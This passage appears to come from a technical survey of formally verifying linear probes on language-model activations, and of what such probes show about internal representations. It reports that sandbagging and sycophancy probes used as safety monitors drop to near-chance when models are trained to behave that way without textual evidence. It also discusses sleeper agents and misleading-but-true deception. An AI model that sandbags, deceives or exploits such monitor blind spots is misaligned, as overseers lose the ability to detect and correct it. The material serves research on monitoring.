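The same cancellation works in many language models. Suppose a probe for harmful requests reads the last layer's output activation x at the final token of a prompt. We want to prove that whenever the probe flags the prompt, the model ranks token A, say "Sorry", above token B, say "Sure".

Llama models first divide x by its root mean square, rms(x), and multiply each coordinate by a learned gain gᵢ. They then compute a score for each token, its logit, as the dot product of the result with that token's weight vector u. The difference between the two logits is

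logit(A) − logit(B) = Σᵢ gᵢ(u_A,i − u_B,i)xᵢ / rms(x)

Since rms(x) is positive, A outranks B exactly when the numerator is positive, and the numerator is linear in x. To prove the property, we minimise the numerator over all activations in the region with w·x + b ≥ t. This is a linear program if the region is a polytope.

Take the earlier probe with w = (3, −4), b = −2 and t = 0, and let the numerator be x₁ − x₂. Over the box [0, 5] × [0, 2], the minimum is 2/3, at the point (2/3, 0), so A outranks B whenever the probe raises a flag. We can check this by hand, because

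x₁ − x₂ = ⅓(3x₁ − 4x₂) + ⅓x₂

If the probe raises a flag, 3x₁ − 4x₂ is more than 2, and x₂ is never negative in this box, so x₁ + x₂ is more than 2/3.

The property fails over the larger box [−5, 5] × [−5, 2], where the minimum is −0.75, at (−5, −4.25). The probe's score is exactly 0 at that point, but it is 0.2 at (−5, −4.3), so the probe raises a flag there even though B outranks A.

The proof has to limit the activations to a region unless the probe is a copy of the logit difference. Over all of activation space, the probe's flag can guarantee the ranking only if the numerator's weights are a positive multiple of w. Otherwise we can move x in a direction that lowers the numerator without lowering the probe's score, until B outranks A.

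We might also want to prove that B never ranks first when the probe raises a flag. The solver then looks for an activation where the probe raises a flag and B outranks every other token. The ranking condition adds one linear inequality for each other token in the vocabulary.

In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) solved this problem without a probe. They checked language and translation models for tokens that can't rank first for any activation. If the logits have no constant terms, this happens when a token's weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others. A linear program can test this exactly, but it was slow for vocabularies above 1,000 tokens, so they first ran a quick search for an activation that puts the token first and used the program only where the search failed. None of the 7 language models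 had such tokens, but 13 of the 143 translation models did. Most of the affected tokens were rare fragments that hardly matter for translation.

Their result applies to real text more easily than most proofs about activations. If no activation with coordinates between −100 and 100 makes a particular token top-ranked, then no text does either, as long as the model's activations stay within those limits. This rules the token out of the model's output only when the model always picks its top-ranked token. Models often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a lower-ranked token can still appear.

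To limit that risk, we need the size of the logit difference as well as its sign, so rms(x) no longer cancels. In the smaller box, rms(x) is at most √((25 + 4)/2) ≈ 3.81, so the logit difference is at least 0.667/3.81 ≈ 0.175. This makes A at least e^0.175 ≈ 1.19 times as likely as B. The true minimum is higher, about 1.62 times, because the numerator is smallest at a different point from where rms(x) is largest.

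GPT-2 uses a different normalisation, which subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and adds a learned constant to each coordinate. Those constants contribute a fixed amount c to the logit difference. Multiplying the logit difference by the standard deviation σ(x) gives a linear function plus c·σ(x), which we can still minimise efficiently if c is positive. If c is negative, the problem is hard in general, and a solver may only be able to bound the minimum.

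### Why earlier layers are harder

A probe at the last layer adds little because the logits already show what the model is about to output. Probes on middle layers are more interesting, but a proof about the next token then has to cover all the layers that follow, which is 58 layers for a probe at layer 22 of Llama-3.3-70B.

Those layers use attention, so the next token depends on the layer-22 activations at every position, including those the probe doesn't read. For a 100-token prompt, the region needs limits on 819,200 coordinates instead of 8,192. Leaving out the first 22 layers saves about a quarter of the work, but bounding the other 58 is still far beyond current solvers and computationally hard in general. Even a successful proof would cover only one token, because the model feeds each token it generates back through all its layers.

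Researchers are working on tighter bounds for such layers. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify that properties of attention hold under every small change to a given input, for example that the same few tokens keep receiving the most attention. Their method keeps the constraint that attention weights sum to 1, while bounding each weight with a separate interval loses it.

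### Proving how well a model performs a task

Another option is to work out how a model performs a task and use that to shorten the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 tiny transformers, trained from different random starting points to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward block.

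They found that the attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. The shorter a proof is, the more of this explanation it has to use:

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate what the head attends to from what it copies | About 34 million | 95.3% |
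| Also use the pattern in the attention weights | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof saves work because attention computes a weighted average. To show that the model gets 12, 40, 7, 25 right, the proof needs to check only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and one other, such as 12, 40, 12, 25. The third proof avoids even these checks by assuming the worst case for several parts of the model separately. Those worst cases may not occur together, so the bound is looser.

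Compact proofs give a lower bound on the whole model's accuracy over every possible input, which a probe certificate can't do. They also test the explanation they are based on. Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of the same length, the bounds were better when the model matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations by accuracy and simplicity.

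Such a proof requires understanding the model almost completely, and small gaps in that understanding add up. The matrix that determines attention in these models is close to a very simple one, with a main component about 620 times as large as the next. But when the researchers simplified each of the matrices that produce it and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the proof worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. If so, the method will be hard to extend to deep models.

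### Proving that a circuit matches the model

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. They usually test a candidate circuit by fixing everything outside it, for instance at zero, and checking on some examples whether the output barely changes.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace these examples with a proof. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, give both the same input and use a verifier to prove that their outputs differ by at most a chosen amount for every input in a region. A second kind of proof lets the parts outside the circuit take any values they could have for inputs in a region, instead of fixing them.

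On four image datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits chosen by testing also matched the network over the whole input region. The verified circuits all did, by construction, and they were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they contained 19 of the network's filters on average, compared with 16 for the circuits chosen by testing. Finding a verified circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, while testing took less than a second. The second kind of proof took up to 90 minutes.

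These proofs compare two computations inside the network, while a probe certificate does not identify which parts of the network produce an output. But the method needs a verifier that can handle the full network, and Hadad and colleagues have so far applied it only to fairly small vision models.

They also show that a circuit can be larger than it needs to be even when removing any single part would break it. Suppose three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, all 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing either copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a smaller circuit with the same output.

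### A verified circuit in a modified GPT-2

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit in a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. The circuit's task is to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. It has three connections: from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward block, from that block to one attention head, and from that head to the logits of the two quote characters.

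The proofs cover 1,280 prompts and four properties:

- The circuit chooses the correct quote on every prompt.
- Changing irrelevant content doesn't change its choice.
- Each connection is necessary, since removing any one of them changes the choice on 640 prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every coordinate of the final activation moves by up to 0.01.

Testing all 1,280 prompts would establish the first property. The last property needs a proof because it covers infinitely many activations. With only two candidate tokens, the circuit's last step is a linear classifier, so its certified radius can be computed with the formula for a probe's per-coordinate radius. The smallest radius was 0.01515 and the median was 0.0226. The whole verification took 67 seconds.

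Unlike a probe certificate, the proofs start from actual text and end at the output, so they avoid the question of whether an activation is reachable. But Somani had to change the model to make them possible. The model uses sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax, and piecewise-linear units in its feed-forward blocks. Somani removed all 25 normalisation layers, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. The biggest change was to replace the attention head's learned way of choosing tokens with a short program based on token identities and positions, so the proofs don't show how the original head worked.

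Somani had first tried to find exact circuits without inserting programs. One circuit for closing brackets, a task almost identical to the quote task, was correct on all the prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. The next, selected using more data, was correct on 255 of 256. A third was correct on all 512 new prompts, but it contained all 144 attention heads, so it did little to show where the behaviour comes from. The quote circuit was verified only on the 1,280 listed prompts, so errors on other prompts don't contradict the proof. A solver did find a counterexample outside the list.

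The model has another way to close quotes. Before any programs were installed, Somani switched off two attention heads, including the one in the final circuit, and the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. So a proof that a circuit works, and even that each of its connections is necessary within it, doesn't show that the model depends on that circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) similarly notes that the methods of Gross and Hadad and their colleagues certify the behaviour of a model or a circuit but don't identify a unique correct circuit.

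## What does a verified probe show about the model's internal representations?

A proof that a probe flags every activation in some region is not enough to conclude that the host model represents deception, and does so along the probe's weight vector w. That conclusion requires four further conditions, any of which can fail while the proof still holds. The probe's success has to come from what the model computes, not from the probe's own training. The probe has to detect deception rather than something that usually accompanies it. The data have to support w over other directions that classify equally well. The model's output has to depend on the information the probe detects.

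### Does the probe do the work?

Different texts produce different activations, so a flexible enough probe with enough training data could learn to predict almost any property of a text, including properties the model doesn't compute. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this problem. It trains probes to predict the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

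| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe learns random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe is more selective, but it still gets 71.2% of the random labels right. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0).

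*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its probing method reached 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A random label attached to a word depends only on the word's identity, which activations encode, so a high control score may partly show that word identity is easy to read.

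A control task also has to match the shortcut it is meant to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at early positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes outperform this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

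A certificate can't replace such a test. Cover's theorem shows that a linear probe on activations with 4,096 coordinates can fit labels assigned by coin toss to about 4,000 texts. Each text's activation then has a positive certified radius, and the proofs are as valid as those for a probe trained on real labels.

### Truth, or something that goes with it?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property itself. But a probe that detects a correlate can be just as selective, because the correlate also predicts real labels better than it predicts random ones.

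Probes for truth are the best-studied example. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on activations from the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. On scientific facts, a topic missing from the probes' training data, the probes were 81–83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

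If the probes had ignored the word "not" entirely, they would have got only about 18% of the negated facts right (100% minus 82%). They apparently responded to it, but far too weakly. These probes were small ReLU networks, so the exact figures may not hold for linear probes, but a linear probe can also pick up a correlate of the property it is meant to detect.

Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties that could be mistaken for truth in such data, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easily verified online". Better data can rule out some of them, but not all. Researchers can only label statements they know to be true or false, which excludes most of the cases where truth and common belief differ.

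Training a probe without truth labels doesn't ensure that it detects truth. Contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues, trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1 and are far apart. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes met both conditions but were only 50–57% accurate. At two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation, with average outputs of at least 0.97 for statements without "not" and below 0.04 for statements with it. Logical consistency is also not enough to identify truth, because the probabilities that a statement is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1.

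In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple, uncontroversial statements, paired many of them with their opposites, and trained linear probes on three LLaMA-2 models. Including the opposites helps separate truth from features that correlate with it. For example, "Paris" and "France" are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true. Suppose the first coordinate tracks truth and the second tracks association. The difference between the means of true and false statements might be (2, 2) for ordinary statements and (2, −2) for negated ones. Averaging the two gives (2, 0), where only the truth coordinate is nonzero.

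Marks and Tegmark's probes generalised much better. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the truth probes were detecting more than plausibility. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't tell whether the probes detect truth or what is commonly believed.

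Negation is a hard test for a linear probe. If adding "not" moved every activation by the same vector, a true statement, a false one and their negations would form an XOR pattern. Any linear probe would misclassify at least one of the four, so its accuracy on a balanced set of such statements couldn't exceed 75%.

Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of a 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separate in one direction and their negations separate in the opposite direction. This is what would happen if adding "not" shifted every statement's activations by the same vector, in which case no linear probe could classify both kinds of statement correctly. In later layers, both separate in the same direction. A linear probe that works on both must therefore rely on something the model did in between to combine "not" with the rest of the sentence. Because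 this argument applies to every linear probe, it supports a conclusion about the model that a certificate for one probe can't.

Probes used as safety monitors can also depend on evidence in the text, and those that do add little to a monitor that reads the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes that detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. The text often reveals these behaviours, for instance in the system prompt or the model's written reasoning. Removing the revealing tokens lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. On models trained to behave this way without mentioning it, the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, close to guessing, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text. The bias probe scored 0.58, compared with 0.74.

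Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Establishing that a probe detects deception also requires knowing which examples are deceptive, and this can be uncertain. Smith and Chughtai (2025) ask whether a sleeper agent that misbehaves on a cue is strategically deceptive or merely has a conditioned reflex. The answer depends on the model's beliefs and goals, and they argue that for current models there may be no determinate answer. Cooney and colleagues concluded that for most existing models trained to lie, there isn't good enough evidence that the model believes the opposite of what it says.

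### Many directions fit the same data

Even if the property is the right one, the data may not determine the direction. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the earlier probe, which has weights (3, −4) and constant −2, and that coordinate is 0 for every text anyone has run. Probes with weights (3, −4, 0) and (3, −4, 12) then produce identical scores on those texts, so they have the same accuracy, AUROC and false positive rate. But their weight vectors are about 67 degrees apart. The vectors have lengths of 5 and 13, so the certified radius at (4, 1, 0) is 6/5 = 1.2 for the first probe and 6/13, or about 0.46, for the second.

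When the differences between activations don't span the whole space, probes can give every text the same score but have different certified radii. We can add to the probe's weight vector w any nonzero vector u at right angles to all those differences, and adjust the constant to keep every score unchanged. If w is at right angles to u, its length grows from ‖w‖ to √(‖w‖² + ‖u‖²), and every certified radius shrinks by the same factor. With 2,000 texts and the 8,192 coordinates of Llama-3.3-70B, there are at least 6,193 independent directions to choose u from. We can't distinguish these probes using held-out texts that are among the 2,000.

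The training method determines the component of the probe's weights that is orthogonal to all the training activations. A penalty on the squared weights removes this component. Plain gradient descent without a penalty leaves it at its starting value, because each update is a weighted sum of training activations. Two developers with the same data and equally accurate probes could therefore report different radii because of their random starting points. The larger radius isn't evidence that its probe describes the model better.

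With more texts than coordinates, the ambiguity is no longer exact, but it can still be large. If the third coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0, a weight of 12 would typically change the score by 0.12. That would alter few verdicts, and the radius would still be 0.46. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance before training, a common preprocessing step, produces such weights because converting back inflates the weights on coordinates that barely vary (Jiang, 2026, *Refit the Probe*). In one of Jiang's models, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one.

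*DirectProbe* (2021) recommends studying the arrangement of the activations instead of any single classifier. It calls the set of all classifiers that fit the data the "version space" and notes that a wider gap between the classes leaves room for more such classifiers. A property that is very easy to decode may therefore have a poorly determined direction.

Regions shaped by the data avoid part of this problem. An ellipsoid with the covariance of the activations has no width along u, so both probes have the same lowest score within it. But a certified radius also covers changes along directions where the activations don't vary.

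Even with unlimited data, the direction that classifies best may not be the one along which the model encodes the property. Marks and Tegmark explain this with a second feature whose direction is not orthogonal to that of truth. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to an activation, falsehood adds (−1, 0), and the second feature adds a varying multiple of (1, 1). The best classifier uses the direction (1, −1) because it cancels the second feature. The difference between the class means points along (1, 0), the direction that encodes truth in this example.

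### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Researchers test whether a direction affects the model's output by changing the activation along that direction. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, and ablation removes the activation's component along it.

Marks and Tegmark took models that were labelling statements as true or false and shifted the activations of false statements towards those of true ones. They measured how far this moved the model's answer, from 0 for no change to 1 for the answer it gives to true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a logistic regression direction trained on statements about cities scored 0.13, while the difference of class means scored 0.77. The two were about equally accurate as classifiers on the test statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, their steering scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58.

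Steering can also succeed with the wrong concept. Steering along the difference of means between probable and improbable text scored 0.70 in the smaller model, although that direction classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suspect this worked because probable statements were nearly always true in the test set.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared methods for detection and steering on Llama-3.1-8B. For deception, logistic regression detected best on unfamiliar data, but the difference of means steered better. On one test set, steering towards deception with the logistic regression direction made the model slightly less likely to judge a transcript deceptive. The same split between the two methods appeared for high-stakes conversations but reversed for sycophancy, possibly because of how the researchers built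 that dataset. Detection and steering also worked best at different layers. For high-stakes conversations, detection was best at layer 20 and steering at layers 6 to 10.

Changing the model's judgement of a text also didn't reliably change its behaviour. On real conversations, strong steering with the difference of means moved the model's assessment of whether the stakes were high by 1.34 times the gap between the two classes, but the rating of its replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 10. A language model gave these ratings, and Bajwa and Poesio didn't check them against human ratings.

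Ablation seems to be a more direct test. If ŵ is w scaled to length 1, it replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

The original probe's score is then b for every activation. In our example, b is −2 and the threshold is 0, so we can prove that the probe never flags an activation again. This does not establish that the information is gone, or that a model which still performs well didn't need it.

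Jiang shows that the effect of an ablation on the output doesn't reliably show whether later layers depend on a value or whether the activation still contains it. Suppose an activation stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still read y from the second. If the later layers use the second coordinate, the output doesn't change, even though they depend on y. If they use the first, the output gets worse, even though y is still available.

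In experiments with small models, ablating the probe's direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third on a task that required tracking how deeply brackets were nested, but a probe refitted afterward was still 100% accurate. In two other tasks, tracking whether a count was odd and combining reorderings of three objects, ablation reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Ablating a direction that detects a feature perfectly may therefore fail to remove the feature.

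A more thorough method is to fit a probe, delete its direction, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing. In the tasks where deleting a single direction had barely reduced accuracy, deleting all the directions found this way removed 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of model and task. Deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%, so the models did depend on the information the probes had found.

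These models had only four layers and 128 coordinates. In larger pretrained models with 768 coordinates, a probe could usually still read the information after the process had deleted 256 directions, the maximum allowed. Even when new probes fail, the model may still be able to use the information. In one run, deleting 23 directions reduced new probes to 51.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but the model solved the task as well as before. Linear erasure can't rule out that a later layer recovers the property nonlinearly.

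### Four claims about arithmetic

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested several of these steps on the same activations. They gave sums and products of numbers up to 99 to GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and analysed only the problems that each model answered correctly. Arithmetic is convenient because we can name the intermediate quantities, such as digits, carries and partial products. The researchers defined 108 such concepts and looked for each one at five layers, at the equals sign just before the answer. They did this with each of three ways of preprocessing the activations, which gave 4,860 combinations, or cells, across the three models.

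A claim about how a model represents a concept can mean one of four things. The first is that the concept is decodable, meaning that the mean activation changes with the concept's value by more than chance would explain. The second is that the activations form a particular shape, such as a circle. The third is that this shape belongs to the concept and doesn't come from a related one. The fourth is that the model uses the shape, meaning that the model's output depends on it.

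| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | The means for different values vary more than after random relabelling | 1,445 of 1,620 cells without preprocessing (89%) |
| Shape | A named shape explains the activations better than a smooth curve | A ribbon or a torus in all 338 strongly supported comparisons |
| Ownership | The shape's advantage over the smooth curve grows when the related concepts are removed | 253 of 1,330 cells (19%) |
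| Causal use | Ablating the shape's directions affects the answer clearly more than ablating random ones | About 42% of the same 1,330 cells |

A ribbon here is a helix whose radius changes with the value, and a torus combines two circles. The denominators differ because the later tests pool all three kinds of preprocessing and apply only to cells with a well-supported shape and a list of related concepts. Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests.

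Decodability was common partly because the concepts overlap. Depending on the model and task, 78–91% of concept pairs had directions more closely aligned than chance would produce. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, multiplying the units digits gives 21, which determines both the final digit 1 and the carry 2, so activations that encode 21 also make that digit and the carry decodable. The units digit of a product owned its shape in none of the 30 cells tested. Across both tasks, answer digits and carries owned none of their 217 shapes.

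Ownership and use were nearly unrelated. Ablation affected the output in 41% of the cells with an owned shape and 42% of those without one. On average, ablating all the probe's directions lowered the models' accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, and ablating only those the shape occupies lowered it by 7.7 points, or 61% as much. This ratio ranged from 32% for addition in Llama to 70% for addition in GPT-J. The shape occupied at most five dimensions, compared with a median of nine for the probe.

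The figure of 46 depends heavily on the study's rules. A shape counts as inherited if it survives the removal of related concepts but with a smaller advantage, and a quantity that another fully determines is almost certain to fail this test. The 81% inheritance rate therefore partly reflects how arithmetic works. Of the 253 owned shapes, 103 also affected the output, and 57 of those missed the final count only because the evidence for their shape fell short of the strictest grade. The 46 cells also aren't independent, since they come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept. The study does establish that some of the four claims often hold while others fail for the same activations, and a linear probe's accuracy measures only decodability.

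### When does an activation represent something?

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a representation, but philosophers of cognitive science usually apply stricter criteria. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for activations to represent a property: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property.

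A probe can test whether activations carry information about a property. If the property is present in half of all texts, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about it. If a probe's average loss on new texts is 0.2 bits, at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the property. A certificate can't provide this bound because it contains neither texts nor labels.

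Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the requirement of use with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Anyone can make excellent forecasts by reversing his tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or invest according to them. A probe can likewise turn activations into accurate predictions that have no effect on what the model does. Harding's test is to intervene so that every plausible probe loses information about the property, while information about other properties stays the same, and then check whether the model performs worse. Jiang's refitted probes show why defeating one probe isn't enough. A certificate covers only one probe and none of the later layers. A proof that covers the probe and the later layers together can show that a flag guarantees some output throughout a region, but the flag and the output might still both result from a third property.

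Misrepresentation matters because it explains mistakes. In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. A certificate can prove that a probe flags every activation in a region as deceptive. If an honest answer's activation falls inside that region, the probe is wrong about that answer. But the model misrepresents the answer only if its later layers also treat it as deceptive.

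*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third of these criteria and objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes explanations less general. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, argues that misrepresentation is essential and that a statistical measure of information can't account for it. A language model that continues a text with a falsehood may be predicting the next token well, so it is unclear by what standard its internal state is wrong.

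### What verification contributes

Certificates can still improve research on representations because they must specify the threshold, tokens and range of activations they cover. A claim to have found "the deception direction" may leave these open. The deception probe's detection rate was 96% or 73%, depending on how researchers calculated the threshold, and a certificate would have had to state the threshold's value.

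Proofs can also distinguish between probes with identical test results, such as those with weights (3, −4, 0) and (3, −4, 12). If the third coordinate of the activation (4, 1, 0) falls by 0.5, only the second probe stops flagging it. A developer can then look for texts that change this coordinate, or retrain the second probe with a penalty on its weights.

Verification is particularly good at refuting interpretations of a probe. Suppose someone claims that a sandbagging probe with weights w doesn't depend on textual evidence. If removing that evidence shifts activations by roughly the same vector v across inputs, a large w·v shows that the claim is false. If w·v is 0, the probe may still depend on another correlate of sandbagging that nobody has thought to test.

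### Which claim needs which evidence?

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a certificate contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The probe gives one verdict throughout a region | A proof for the exact weights, constant and threshold | All of it |
| The property is decodable from the activations | Accuracy on new texts, compared with a suitable control task | Nothing, since a probe for random labels can have one too |
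| The probe detects this property and not a correlate | Tests in which the two come apart, such as negated statements or text without explicit evidence | It can prove or refute insensitivity to a known shift |
| The property has one particular direction | Agreement between training methods, and failure of refitted probes once that direction is gone | Nothing, and the certified radius can depend on parts of w that the data don't determine |
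| The shape of the activations belongs to this concept | The shape remains after the removal of related concepts | Nothing |
| The model's output depends on the information | An intervention that defeats every plausible probe, compared with random interventions of the same size | Nothing by itself; a joint proof with the later layers can link the verdict to the output |
| The model represents the property in Harding's sense | Information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation | It can identify texts that the probe provably gets wrong |
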